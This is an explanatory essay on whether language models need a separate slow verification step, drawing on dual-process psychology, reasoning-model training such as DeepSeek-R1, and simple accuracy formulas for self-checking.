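# Whether language models need a slow verification process like deliberate human checking

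## The question, and how a language model produces an answer

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write fluent text on almost any subject, and their wrong answers are often as well written as their right ones. People make fluent mistakes too, but they sometimes catch them by checking an answer before they commit to it. Researchers disagree about whether language models do anything comparable and whether they need to.

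A short puzzle shows what such a test involves. Somebody pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people first answer ten cents. One line of arithmetic shows that this is wrong, because if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents. In a passage quoted in the essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick attribute the temptation to say ten cents to the way $1.10 splits into a dollar and ten cents. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) includes the puzzle in a three-item test of how readily people resist the first answer that comes to mind.

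Verification, or checking, means testing an existing answer, with the possibility of rejecting it. A candidate answer is one that is complete but not yet accepted. A checker is whatever tests it, which can be the model that produced it, another model, a program or a person. Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind called System 1 and a slow, deliberate kind called System 2. (Many psychologists now say Type 1 and Type 2.) In the usual account, ten cents comes from System 1 and the line of arithmetic from System 2.

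Nye, Tessler and colleagues gave the puzzle to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and then varied the total price (*Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, 2021).

| Total price in the question | GPT-3's answer | What the pair would then cost | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $0.10 | $1.20 | $0.05 |
| $1.20 | $0.20 | $1.40 | $0.10 |
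| $1.30 | $0.30 | $1.60 | $0.15 |
| $1.70 | $0.70 | $2.40 | $0.35 |

Each answer is the total minus one dollar. The error changed with the numbers, so GPT-3 was doing more than repeating a famous wrong answer from its training text. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and the example matters only for the kind of error it shows, in which the model follows a plausible procedure, gets a tidy result, and doesn't check that result against the question.

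### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of the process. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The software around the model picks a token from that distribution, usually a probable one, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. The model is a transformer, a neural network with many layers. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and at every layer a mechanism called attention updates those numbers with information from other tokens. This is how the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" come to include information about the class. One pass through all the layers is called a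 forward pass, and it yields one new token.

The network gets its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to make it better at predicting the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adapts the base model, typically using examples of good replies and people's rankings of the model's own replies.

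Where in this process could a check take place? Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write generation as a series of decisions. The state sₜ is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action aₜ is a choice of one token from the vocabulary, and the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ⊕ aₜ

where ⊕ means "add to the end". Adding a token is the only action there is. The model cannot delete one, and no step sends a finished answer back for correction. Moreover, when the model picks the "10" in "10 cents", the finished sentence does not exist yet, so no pass up to that point can have tested it. A test has to come afterwards, either as more tokens or as a separate process, and generation will run to its end whether or not anything of the sort happens.

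The way a language model generates text doesn't require it to check its answers, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. A network can compute a good deal about a likely answer before it writes the first word, and post-training can teach it to review its work. Concluding that models never check anything would be an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

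### Chain of thought and reasoning models

The simplest way to make a model do more work is to have it write intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain of thought. A user can prompt this by showing the model a few worked examples or just adding "Let's think step by step" (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). For the puzzle, a model might write that the ball costs x and the bat x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05.

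When a model writes out its reasoning, each line becomes input for the next. This matters because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Millière and Buckner note that chain of thought lets models solve step-by-step problems that no single pass could solve. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) gives a more modest explanation, that smaller steps make the correct answer more probable at each stage.

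Chain of thought by itself produces an answer without necessarily checking it. For example, a model can write four lines of algebra, make a mistake in the third, and report the result without substituting it back into the original problem.

Reasoning models take the idea further. They are language models trained to write a long working-out, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. An early and influential one was OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the announcement, compared o1 with the company's ordinary model GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy rose with more training and with more computing time per question. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", though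 it did not show users the raw traces.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller recipe. Guo and colleagues started from a base model and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned in a loop:

1. The model receives a question and a template that asks for the reasoning first and the answer second, each inside its own markers.
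2. It writes 16 separate outputs.
3. A program scores each one. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known solution, and in coding it runs the code against test cases. There is a further reward for keeping to the format.
4. The algorithm converts each score rᵢ into an "advantage", Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores).
5. It then adjusts the weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, within limits on how far the model may move at once.

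If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format, each right output gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This advantage applies to the whole output, so a trace that reached the right answer through a careful check gets the same advantage as one that reached it by luck.

During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its traces grew much longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, in passages where the model went back over what it had written. A reflection is the part of a trace that follows a first candidate answer and re-examines it. Researchers disagree about how much reflections achieve. Guo and colleagues rewarded correct answers and did not ask for reflections, but they appeared during training.

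It built on something the model already did, though. Clay and colleagues tested what reinforcement learning needs to start from by rewarding models only when they produced one particular line from a film. A model that already wrote the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned to produce it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit for near misses avoided this problem, but with an all-or-nothing reward, training could only reinforce what the model already did occasionally. If the same holds for checking, this kind of training can't strengthen it in a base model that never goes back over its answers.

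The training recipe includes a real checker, a program that scores the model's answers using the solution or test cases. This program works only during training, so when a user later asks something new, any checking has to come from habits the model picked up or from something that somebody adds. The recipe also needs questions whose answers a program can score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

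### Early claims that models have only System 1

The idea that these systems have only fast thinking is older than reasoning models, and most statements of it describe systems that answered without first writing out any reasoning. Bengio (2019), in the NeurIPS machine-learning conference keynote *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, put "Current DL" (deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks) under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. He also asked in his slides whether enlarging datasets and models would be enough. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, answered that more data and computing power were "important but insufficient" unless researchers also built in assumptions about how the world is organized.

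Goyal and Bengio's programme covered much more than checking. Bengio listed reasoning, planning and understanding cause and effect among the System 2 tasks, and the main aim was a machine that can handle situations unlike its training data, as a driver handles an unexpected road block. Goyal and Bengio touch on checking indirectly when they remark that even planning relies on System 1 to propose candidate solutions.

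In 2021, Nye and colleagues explicitly compared language models to the human System 1. They wrote that the prominent models of the day were single systems with similar weaknesses, and they added a small program to check the model's output. GPT-3 proposed the next sentence of a simple story, and a second prompt translated the sentence into a command such as "drop(Mary, apple)". The program then compared the command with its record of where everyone was and who held what. If the record showed that Daniel had the apple, the program rejected the sentence and GPT-3 tried again. Across 50 stories, the program rejected 53.1% of the sentences. *ThinkSum* (2022) proposed a related division of labor, with a "controller" to steer the model's knee-jerk responses.

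The claim was still current in mid-2024. In *On logic and generative AI*, a dialogue first published that June, Gurevich and Blass (2024) held that a language model "cannot stop and think", because it uses roughly the same computation for every token, easy or hard. As far as they knew, adding slow thinking was an open problem. OpenAI announced o1 three months later. Gurevich and Blass were right about single tokens, but a model that writes a thousand tokens before its answer uses far more computation to produce it than one that replies at once. Bellini-Leite (2024), in *Dual Process Theory for Large Language Models*, was more guarded. He observed that false and invented answers remained frequent and that larger models might not fix this, and he counted chain of thought among the strategies that mimic Type 2 reasoning.

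By February 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues had assigned ordinary language models to System 1 and reasoning models to System 2 in *From System 1 to System 2*. They treated phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in the reasoning traces as signs of verification. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe training on reasoning traces as a standard stage for the most advanced models. The claim that language models have only System 1 is therefore out of date as a description of how they work.

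We can't tell from the label "System 2" whether a language model checks its answers, because researchers have used the term for different things. Bengio used it in his talk for flexible planning, Nye and colleagues used it for a program that accepts or rejects sentences, and Li and colleagues used it in their survey for long step-by-step working. A model could produce long step-by-step working and still have nothing that rejects a bad answer.

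### The argument for a separate check

The case for giving language models a slow verification process rests on five premises.

1. Fluent generation makes errors that look like right answers. "Ten cents" is grammatical, plausible and of the right size, and nothing in the wording marks it as wrong.
2. Better generation alone will not remove these errors. Larger models, more training and longer working may make them rarer, but enough will remain to matter.
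3. A separate check would catch many of them. It would start from the candidate answer, test it against the question, a rule or some evidence, and be able to reject it.
4. Current models lack such a check, or have only part of one. Before o1, writers could take this almost for granted. Since then it has turned on what happens inside reasoning traces.
5. Users do not reliably supply the check themselves. They may lack the knowledge or the time, or see no reason to doubt a well-written answer.

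The conclusion that developers should build a slow verification process depends on all five premises. For example, developers could wait for better models if those would stop making such errors, or leave the checking to readers if readers could be trusted to notice a wrong answer.

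## What the slow process is in human thinking

The argument for a slow check is based on human thinking, so it matters what the slow process in people is and how well it works. Psychologists have studied this process for about fifty years but disagree about what distinguishes it from fast thinking. Many assumed that it corrects first answers more often than it seems to.

### Four accounts

One of the first accounts of the slow process came from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other, and the task is to choose which cards must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because a 7 with an A on the back would break the rule, but nothing on the back of the 3 could. Only around 10% of people get this right,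 according to *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013). Most choose A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions.

In 1975 Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans asked people to choose cards to test a rule and to explain their choices. When the rule said that a card with an A does *not* have a 3, participants tended to pick the A and the 3, which happens to be correct, and gave good logical reasons. They tended to pick the same cards when the rule said that a card with an A does have a 3, and gave reasons for that choice too, although it was wrong. Wason and Evans concluded that one process had chosen the cards and another had supplied the reasons. On this account, slow thinking comes after the answer and does not test it. In a further experiment, they told separate groups that different solutions were correct and asked each group to explain why. People tended to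 find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and they were generally confident in those reasons.

Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, distinguished the two kinds of thinking by how they compute. An associative system uses similarity and past associations, and a rule-based system works through symbols step by step. When people figure out change at a cash register, sometimes the answer comes to mind immediately and sometimes they have to do the arithmetic they learned at school. The two systems can produce different answers to the same problem at the same time, and Sloman held that the rule-based system can suppress the associative answer but not eliminate it. In a well-known problem, the description of a woman called Linda makes her sound like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller. People tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller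 than a bank teller. This can't be correct, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the wrong answer can still feel right to someone who has followed the proof.

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, gave the slow process a supervisory role. They began with a 1969 survey of 84 people at meetings of psychologists, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents trusted small samples too much. Most of them could have worked out the right answers slowly, with a rough calculation, but didn't. Kahneman (2002), in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, described the supervision in terms that he called anthropomorphic. System 1 generates impressions, and System 2 monitors them and endorses the judgments that people make, sometimes only passively. The monitoring is normally "quite lax". This account comes closest to verification,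 because System 2 has a chance to stop an answer that already exists.

Evans and Stanovich define slow thinking as thinking that requires working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible. Working memory is the limited capacity that people use to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Hypothetical thinking is supposing something without believing it. Checking the answer "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball puzzle takes both, because the person has to suppose that the ball costs ten cents and keep that price in mind while working out the total. Fast processes are autonomous, which means that they run whenever the right stimulus appears and need little or no working memory.

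Evans and Stanovich also avoid the word "system", because the fast kind of thinking covers many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to well-practised skills. They agree with Kahneman that a quick default answer comes first and that slow thinking may or may not intervene. Sloman had both kinds running side by side. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one before a conflict between them could be resolved, and that working memory is too scarce to spend on every problem.

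### Slow, conscious, rule-following, corrective

The properties these accounts associate with System 2 (being slow, conscious, rule-following and corrective) often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Speed is a poor guide to which kind of thinking someone is using. Evans and Stanovich point out that people can apply a rule through working memory quickly and casually, so a fast answer doesn't have to come from an autonomous process. Slow thinking also doesn't have to involve a check. Someone can spend ten minutes on a crossword clue without having a candidate answer to test. Consciousness is also a poor guide, since both kinds of thinking have conscious and unconscious parts. In the card puzzle, people were conscious of their reasons, but those reasons had apparently not produced their choice.

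Any automatic process that a computer program can model follows rules in some sense. People can also practise a rule until they apply it automatically. A beginner and an experienced bookkeeper both use arithmetic to tell that a total is too large, but the beginner has to add up the column, while the bookkeeper may see it at a glance.

Slow thinking does not always correct errors, and the belief that it does causes the most trouble. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that fast thinking produces the errors and slow thinking the right answers. Fast thinking does well in what they call benign environments, where people are well practised with reliable cues. It does badly where no such cues exist, or where someone has arranged them for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Slow thinking can also be biased, because people's beliefs can steer their search for cases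 that support or refute a conclusion.

Bago and De Neys (2016) tested whether slow thinking corrects a fast first answer. Participants answered each problem twice. They gave the first answer immediately, under conditions that left little opportunity to deliberate, such as a tight deadline and a second task that occupied their memory. Then they could take more time and answer again. Many of the people who ended up right had been right the first time, whereas most would have started out wrong if correction were the normal route to a right answer. Some people did change a wrong answer to a right one, but a right answer after long deliberation is weak evidence that deliberation corrected an earlier mistake.

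### What starts a check

The psychologist Valerie Thompson proposes that a "feeling of rightness" determines when slow thinking intervenes. The conference abstract *Instinct vs Reason* describes her view that an intuition has two parts: the answer and a judgment of how right it feels. If the answer feels right enough, the person accepts it without further thought.

Experimenters measure this by asking people for a quick answer and a rating of how right it feels, then giving them time to reconsider. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (2013), by Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, reports two experiments in which the speed of the first answer predicted how right it felt. People who feel sure of a first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often. Evans and Stanovich add that this holds even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to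 accuracy.

This makes the feeling of rightness unreliable for detecting fluent mistakes, so people may be least likely to check the mistakes that most need checking. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) describes how an answer that comes easily can feel so strongly correct that further analysis seems unnecessary. "Ten cents" is such an answer.

Wim De Neys has proposed a different trigger for deliberation. In his 2023 model, fast thinking can produce several intuitions about one problem. One of these may be correct, because people have practised simple logical and numerical rules until they come to mind unprompted. When one intuition is much stronger than the others, the person gives that answer. When two are about equally strong, the person becomes uncertain and deliberates until the uncertainty has dropped. Some evidence suggests that people notice such conflicts. Brain-imaging studies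 that Evans and Stanovich review found activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area associated with detecting conflict, when logic and belief pointed to different answers. The two proposals are compatible, since people report a weaker feeling of rightness on problems that set intuitions against each other.

De Neys's trigger doesn't work for a person who has never learned the relevant rule, because they have no second intuition to conflict with the first. Telling that person to slow down may only make them apply the wrong method more carefully. Kahneman similarly attributed differences in people's ability to correct their intuitions to how readily the relevant rules come to mind.

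### Skipped checks and reasons found afterwards

Kahneman reported that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. He inferred that they hadn't checked their answers, since the problem is easy and a check takes seconds. That inference is reasonable for most of them, but we can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether someone never checked or checked badly.

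In experiments on belief bias, participants read a short argument and judge whether its conclusion must follow from its premises. The experimenters independently vary whether the argument is valid and whether its conclusion is believable. Evans and Stanovich reprint the share of people who accepted each kind of argument, pooled from three experiments published in 1983.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
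|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

One of the invalid arguments was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette. An argument of the same form, with the conclusion that some millionaires are not rich people, was in the group that only 10% accepted. On average, a valid argument raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and a believable conclusion raised it by 47, so people were influenced by logic but more by whether they already agreed with the conclusion.

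When people have to hurry, or hold other information in memory while they reason, their beliefs influence their answers more and they make more mistakes. Evans and Stanovich argue that the added difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because a harder task should push people towards random guessing, which would weaken the influence of belief as well as that of logic. The result suggests that people do some real checking when they have time and working memory to spare, and rely on plausibility when they don't.

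People also need a reason to check, even when they are able to. In another experiment that Evans and Stanovich cite, participants of higher cognitive ability resisted the influence of their beliefs only when the instructions specifically told them to reason logically. The textbook authors in the 1969 survey likewise had the ability but needed a reason to use it.

Asking people to explain their reasoning is not a dependable remedy. Most people who get a reasoning problem right can say how they did it, but Evans and Stanovich knew of no case in which a participant who got one wrong blamed a bias such as belief bias. People who choose the wrong cards in the card puzzle defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. A person may therefore sincerely give a good explanation for either a right or a wrong answer.

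### Whether there are two systems at all

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories are conceptually unclear and rest on questionable methods and too little evidence. In particular, they argued that the features theorists assign to each system don't reliably appear together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh raised a similar objection in 2018. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but a strict two-system theory would allow only two of them. They proposed instead that intuition and deliberation both work by rules, so one theory could cover both.

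Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule*, had already questioned the evidence that Sloman considered strongest, people's apparent belief in two contradictory answers. They replied that such beliefs need not come from separate systems, since a juror can feel pulled towards both verdicts. It is also hard to show that a person holds both beliefs at once rather than alternating between them.

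Evans and Stanovich agree that the large number of labels has caused confusion and that many of the listed features are only typical. But they know of no specific theory that requires all the features to occur together, and they argue that a single property is enough to separate two kinds of process if one kind always has it and the other never does. They cite several kinds of evidence for the distinction, including the effects of time pressure and memory load, differences in brain activity, and the finding that intelligence correlates with performance that depends on slow thinking but hardly at all with fast processing.

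That is a good reply to the complaint about bundles of features, but the defining properties are themselves open to challenge. *Dual process theory and the challenges of functional individuation* (2024) sets out the difficulties. Whether a process runs autonomously depends on the person's current task, because people ignore stimuli that are irrelevant to it. Controlled attention, which underlies working memory, also seems to play a part in many automatic processes. Demand on working memory may therefore be a matter of degree, and theorists would then need a reason to draw the line at a particular level. Psychologists also lack a direct measure of hypothetical thinking and rely on signs of it, such as effort. Brain imaging doesn't show where to draw the line, since regions that researchers associate with automatic behaviour are also active in goal-based reasoning. The paper quotes De Neys,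 whose experiments belong to the dual-process tradition, comparing the choice between one-process and two-process models to a choice between "two different religions".

This dispute matters much less to the question of verification than its tone suggests. Even if the critics are right that people have a single reasoning process that can do more or less work, people under time pressure still lean more on plausibility, and people who feel sure of an answer still reconsider it less. People can also still test a finished answer against a rule. The same process can produce an answer and then check it, just as one person can keep a company's accounts and later audit them. The drawback is that a misunderstanding in the first job will probably carry over into the second.

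### Five conditions for slow verification

We can therefore define slow verification by what it does, without settling how many systems human thinking has. The failures of human checking show what slow verification requires. A process counts as slow verification if it meets all five conditions below.

1. A candidate answer exists, and the checker can reject it. The people who justified whichever card solution they heard were examining an answer, but they had no prospect of giving it up.
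2. The standard is a rule or some evidence, and not how plausible the answer sounds. Many people accepted the argument about cigarettes because they agreed with its conclusion.
3. The check starts when it is needed. A feeling of rightness that depends on speed can't ensure this. A check that runs on every answer can, at a cost in time.
4. The check makes different errors from the process that generated the answer. Suppose a clerk gets 10 sums in 100 wrong. A second clerk who misses one wrong sum in ten will leave a single error, but one who shares the first clerk's misunderstanding may leave all ten.
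5. The verdict changes the output. A person may notice that logic and belief disagree and still give the believable answer.

"Slow" means only that the check takes further work after a candidate answer exists. None of the conditions requires consciousness or a second system. The conditions give quite different results when applied to three familiar activities.

| Condition | Proofreading your own text | Redoing a sum by another method | Defending a first guess |
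|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate that the checker can reject | Yes | Yes | A candidate, but no real prospect of rejection |
| Standard is a rule or evidence | For spelling and grammar, less so for sense | Yes | No, any supporting reason will do |
| Starts when needed | Yes, if it is routine | Only if the person has the habit or a doubt | No, it starts when somebody objects |
| Errors differ from generation | Only partly | Mostly | No |
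| Verdict changes the output | Yes | Yes, if the person resolves a mismatch | No |

Writers who proofread their own work catch only some of their mistakes, because they know what they meant to say and easily read the intended word in place of the one on the page. A sentence that confused them when they wrote it may also confuse them again when they check it. Leaving the text overnight helps a little, but giving it to somebody else helps more, because another reader doesn't know what the writer meant.

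Redoing a calculation by a different method works much better. Someone who has multiplied 17 by 24 digit by digit and got 398 can try 17 × 25 − 17, which is 425 − 17, or 408. The two methods use different steps, so a slip in one is unlikely to produce the same wrong number in the other. A mismatch shows that at least one result is wrong, and the person has to go back to find out which. But if the person copied 24 from an invoice that said 27, both methods will give the same wrong total even when done correctly, and only checking the invoice would reveal the mistake.

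Of the three, defending a first guess looks the most like System 2, because it can be slow, conscious, effortful and full of appeals to rules. But it fails as verification because the person is looking for reasons to keep the answer. Someone defending A and 3 in the card puzzle can explain at length how a 3 with an A behind it would fit the rule. To start checking, they would have to ask which card could prove the rule false, and turn over the 7.

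## When a separate check improves accuracy, and when better first answers would do

A process can meet all five conditions and still make a model's answers worse, because every check sometimes rejects a correct answer. Whether the process improves accuracy depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one, and on how good the first answers are.

### Where checking is easier than answering

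Checking an answer can be easier than finding it when a right answer has to satisfy a known rule, because the candidate answer supplies the information that was hard to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Anyone who can do arithmetic can confirm that x = 5 solves x³ + x = 130, even if they don't know how to solve a cubic equation. Filling in a sudoku may take an hour, but a reader can confirm the solution in a minute or two by checking that it keeps the printed digits and that no digit repeats in any row, column or box.

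A checker for such a rule can be very small. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, a 2025 paper, the task was to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closes correctly. The researchers trained a checker with about a thousand adjustable weights on 441 correct strings and 441 in which a language model had made mistakes. It distinguished correct strings from incorrect ones 93% of the time.

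Other answers don't come with a short test. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts substituting a number into an equation with checking an answer about a medical image. If the candidate answer is "fluid around the left lung", the checker has to look for the fluid, just as the generator did. The six fairly small models in the study accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. They became more selective when the researchers narrowed the question. One copy of the model named a visible difference between the candidate and a rival answer, and a fresh copy looked for that difference without seeing either answer.

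Essays are even harder to check. A reader can verify the dates and quotations, but has to think of the best objection to notice that it's missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that omissions were the hardest flaws for both people and models to detect in a chain of reasoning, since a missing premise, unlike a contradiction, isn't on the page. But people can recognize great prose that they could never write. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own. They call this an aesthetic gap and distinguish it from the computational gap in sudoku, partly because nobody can objectively measure whether the preference is right.

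### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the advantage of checking by what it does to a set of answers. A generator f writes many answers to each question, and their average score is J(f). A verifier g then scores the answers, and a weighting rule w uses those scores to favor some answers over others. In the simplest version, the rule keeps the answers that pass and discards the rest. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

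gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here û_g stands for the verifier's scores, and f[w(û_g)] for the generator's answers after the weighting. If a model's answers are right 60% of the time and the answers that pass are right 77% of the time, the gap is 17 percentage points. A gap of zero means the answers that pass are no better than the original ones. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement. In this example, the relative gap is 17/40, or about 43%.

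Song and colleagues measured how much base models from 2024 gain from filtering their own answers. Each model scored 128 of its own answers to every question. On 4-by-4 sudokus, filtering by these scores raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to about 26%, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. A model must be able to check a sudoku to benefit, even though checking one is easier than solving it. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen few examples of such checks in training.

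On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point, even for a model that got 41% of them right. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that has not learned a fact has little to check an answer against. Davidson and colleagues found that a gap appears while a model is learning. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could judge a proposed cure before they could name the right one, and the gap usually closed with further training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores. They had a gap on facts that had received some coverage and little or no gap on well-covered ones.

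A model that recognizes a fact it can't recall can reject its own wrong answer, but may not be able to correct it. It can also accept outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

### Accuracy after one check

Five quantities determine how accurate a model is after a single check:

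- p is the accuracy of the first answers.
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects.
- r is the repair rate, the share of rejected wrong answers that the model then replaces with right ones.
- f is the false rejection rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejects.
- h is the chance that the model ruins a right answer after the checker has rejected it.

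A right answer stays right unless the checker rejects it and the model then ruins it, which happens with probability fh. A wrong answer becomes right only if the checker rejects it and the model repairs it, which happens with probability dr. The final accuracy A is therefore

A = p(1 − fh) + (1 − p)dr

Suppose that 60% of first answers are right and that r and h are both one half. A selective checker rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while an indiscriminate checker rejects 20% of each.

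| | Selective checker | Indiscriminate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate d | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| False rejection rate f | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Right answers that stay right, p(1 − fh) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Wrong answers repaired, (1 − p)dr | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Final accuracy A | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Chance that a passed answer is right | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The indiscriminate checker leaves the model worse off than no check at all. It repairs 4 answers in every 100 and ruins 6.

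The last row shows how likely an answer is to be right once it has passed the check. Out of 100 answers, the selective checker passes 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the answers it passes are right (54/70). The indiscriminate checker passes 48 right and 32 wrong, so 60% are right (48/80), the same as without checking. Telling users that an answer "has been checked" by the indiscriminate checker would give them no information about whether it is right, though it might well make them more confident in it.

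Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same accounting with two combined rates, a correction rate c = dr and a corruption rate γ = fh. The second step helps only if

c > γ · p / (1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 1.5 when 60% of first answers are right, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A check that helps a mediocre model can therefore lower the accuracy of a better one. With the selective checker, a model that starts at 95% drops to just under 92%, because there are 19 right answers the checker could spoil for each wrong one it could fix.

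Reitich measured a large effect of this kind, although the second step was a new attempt with another model's solution in view, not a check. Llama 3.2 solved 419 of 500 arithmetic problems alone. After seeing solutions by Mistral, a weaker model, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong.

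Repeated checking doesn't remove the limit. If the rates stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches c/(c + γ) regardless of where it starts. That is about 86% for the selective checker and 50% for the indiscriminate one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also treats the rates as constant and derives an upper bound on accuracy over repeated rounds. But constant rates are an optimistic assumption, since a checker that misses a mistake once will often miss it again. When Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of checking and revision, at least two thirds of the initially wrong answers in every dataset ended up wrong and accepted.

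### Errors that the generator and checker share

The detection rate depends on which mistakes the generator makes as well as on how careful the checker is. Suppose that a share s of the wrong answers come from misunderstandings that the checker has too, and that it never catches those. If it catches the others at a rate d₀, then

d = (1 − s)d₀

With d₀ = 0.6 and half of the errors shared, the selective checker's detection rate falls to 0.3 and final accuracy from 69% to 63%. With three quarters shared, accuracy falls to 60%, the same as without the check.

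In Jin and colleagues' experiment, every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer when it had produced that answer itself, even though it wasn't told whose answer it was. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79% of the time it made the same mistake or a compatible one.

A different model makes a better checker than the one that wrote the answer, but perhaps by less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but didn't reduce how often both accepted a false claim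 and rejected the true one.

Stronger generators also make mistakes that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 checkers. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject. Strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so checkers accepted the result. The same checkers accepted nearly all of the strong generators' right answers, so f fell along with d. A check on a strong model is therefore less harmful than the 95% example suggests, but also less useful. Song and colleagues likewise found that the gap shrank as the generator grew and widened as the checker grew, so a checker that worked well with an older generator may need replacing when the generator is upgraded.

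### Turning slow reasoning into fast answers

Raising p from 60% to 70% improves accuracy slightly more than adding the selective checker does, without adding a second step to every answer. If p reached 100%, the formula would reduce to A = 1 − fh, and a check could only lower accuracy. So the most direct objection to building a slow check is that developers should put the effort into better first answers.

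*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) describes how people can, over time, come to use System 1 for problems they first solved with System 2. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried the equivalent with language models by training them to directly give the answers that slower, multi-step methods had produced. For several of these methods, the trained models gave better answers than the original models did when answering directly, and took less compute to run than the slow method. The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails* reports that the approach failed for chain of thought.

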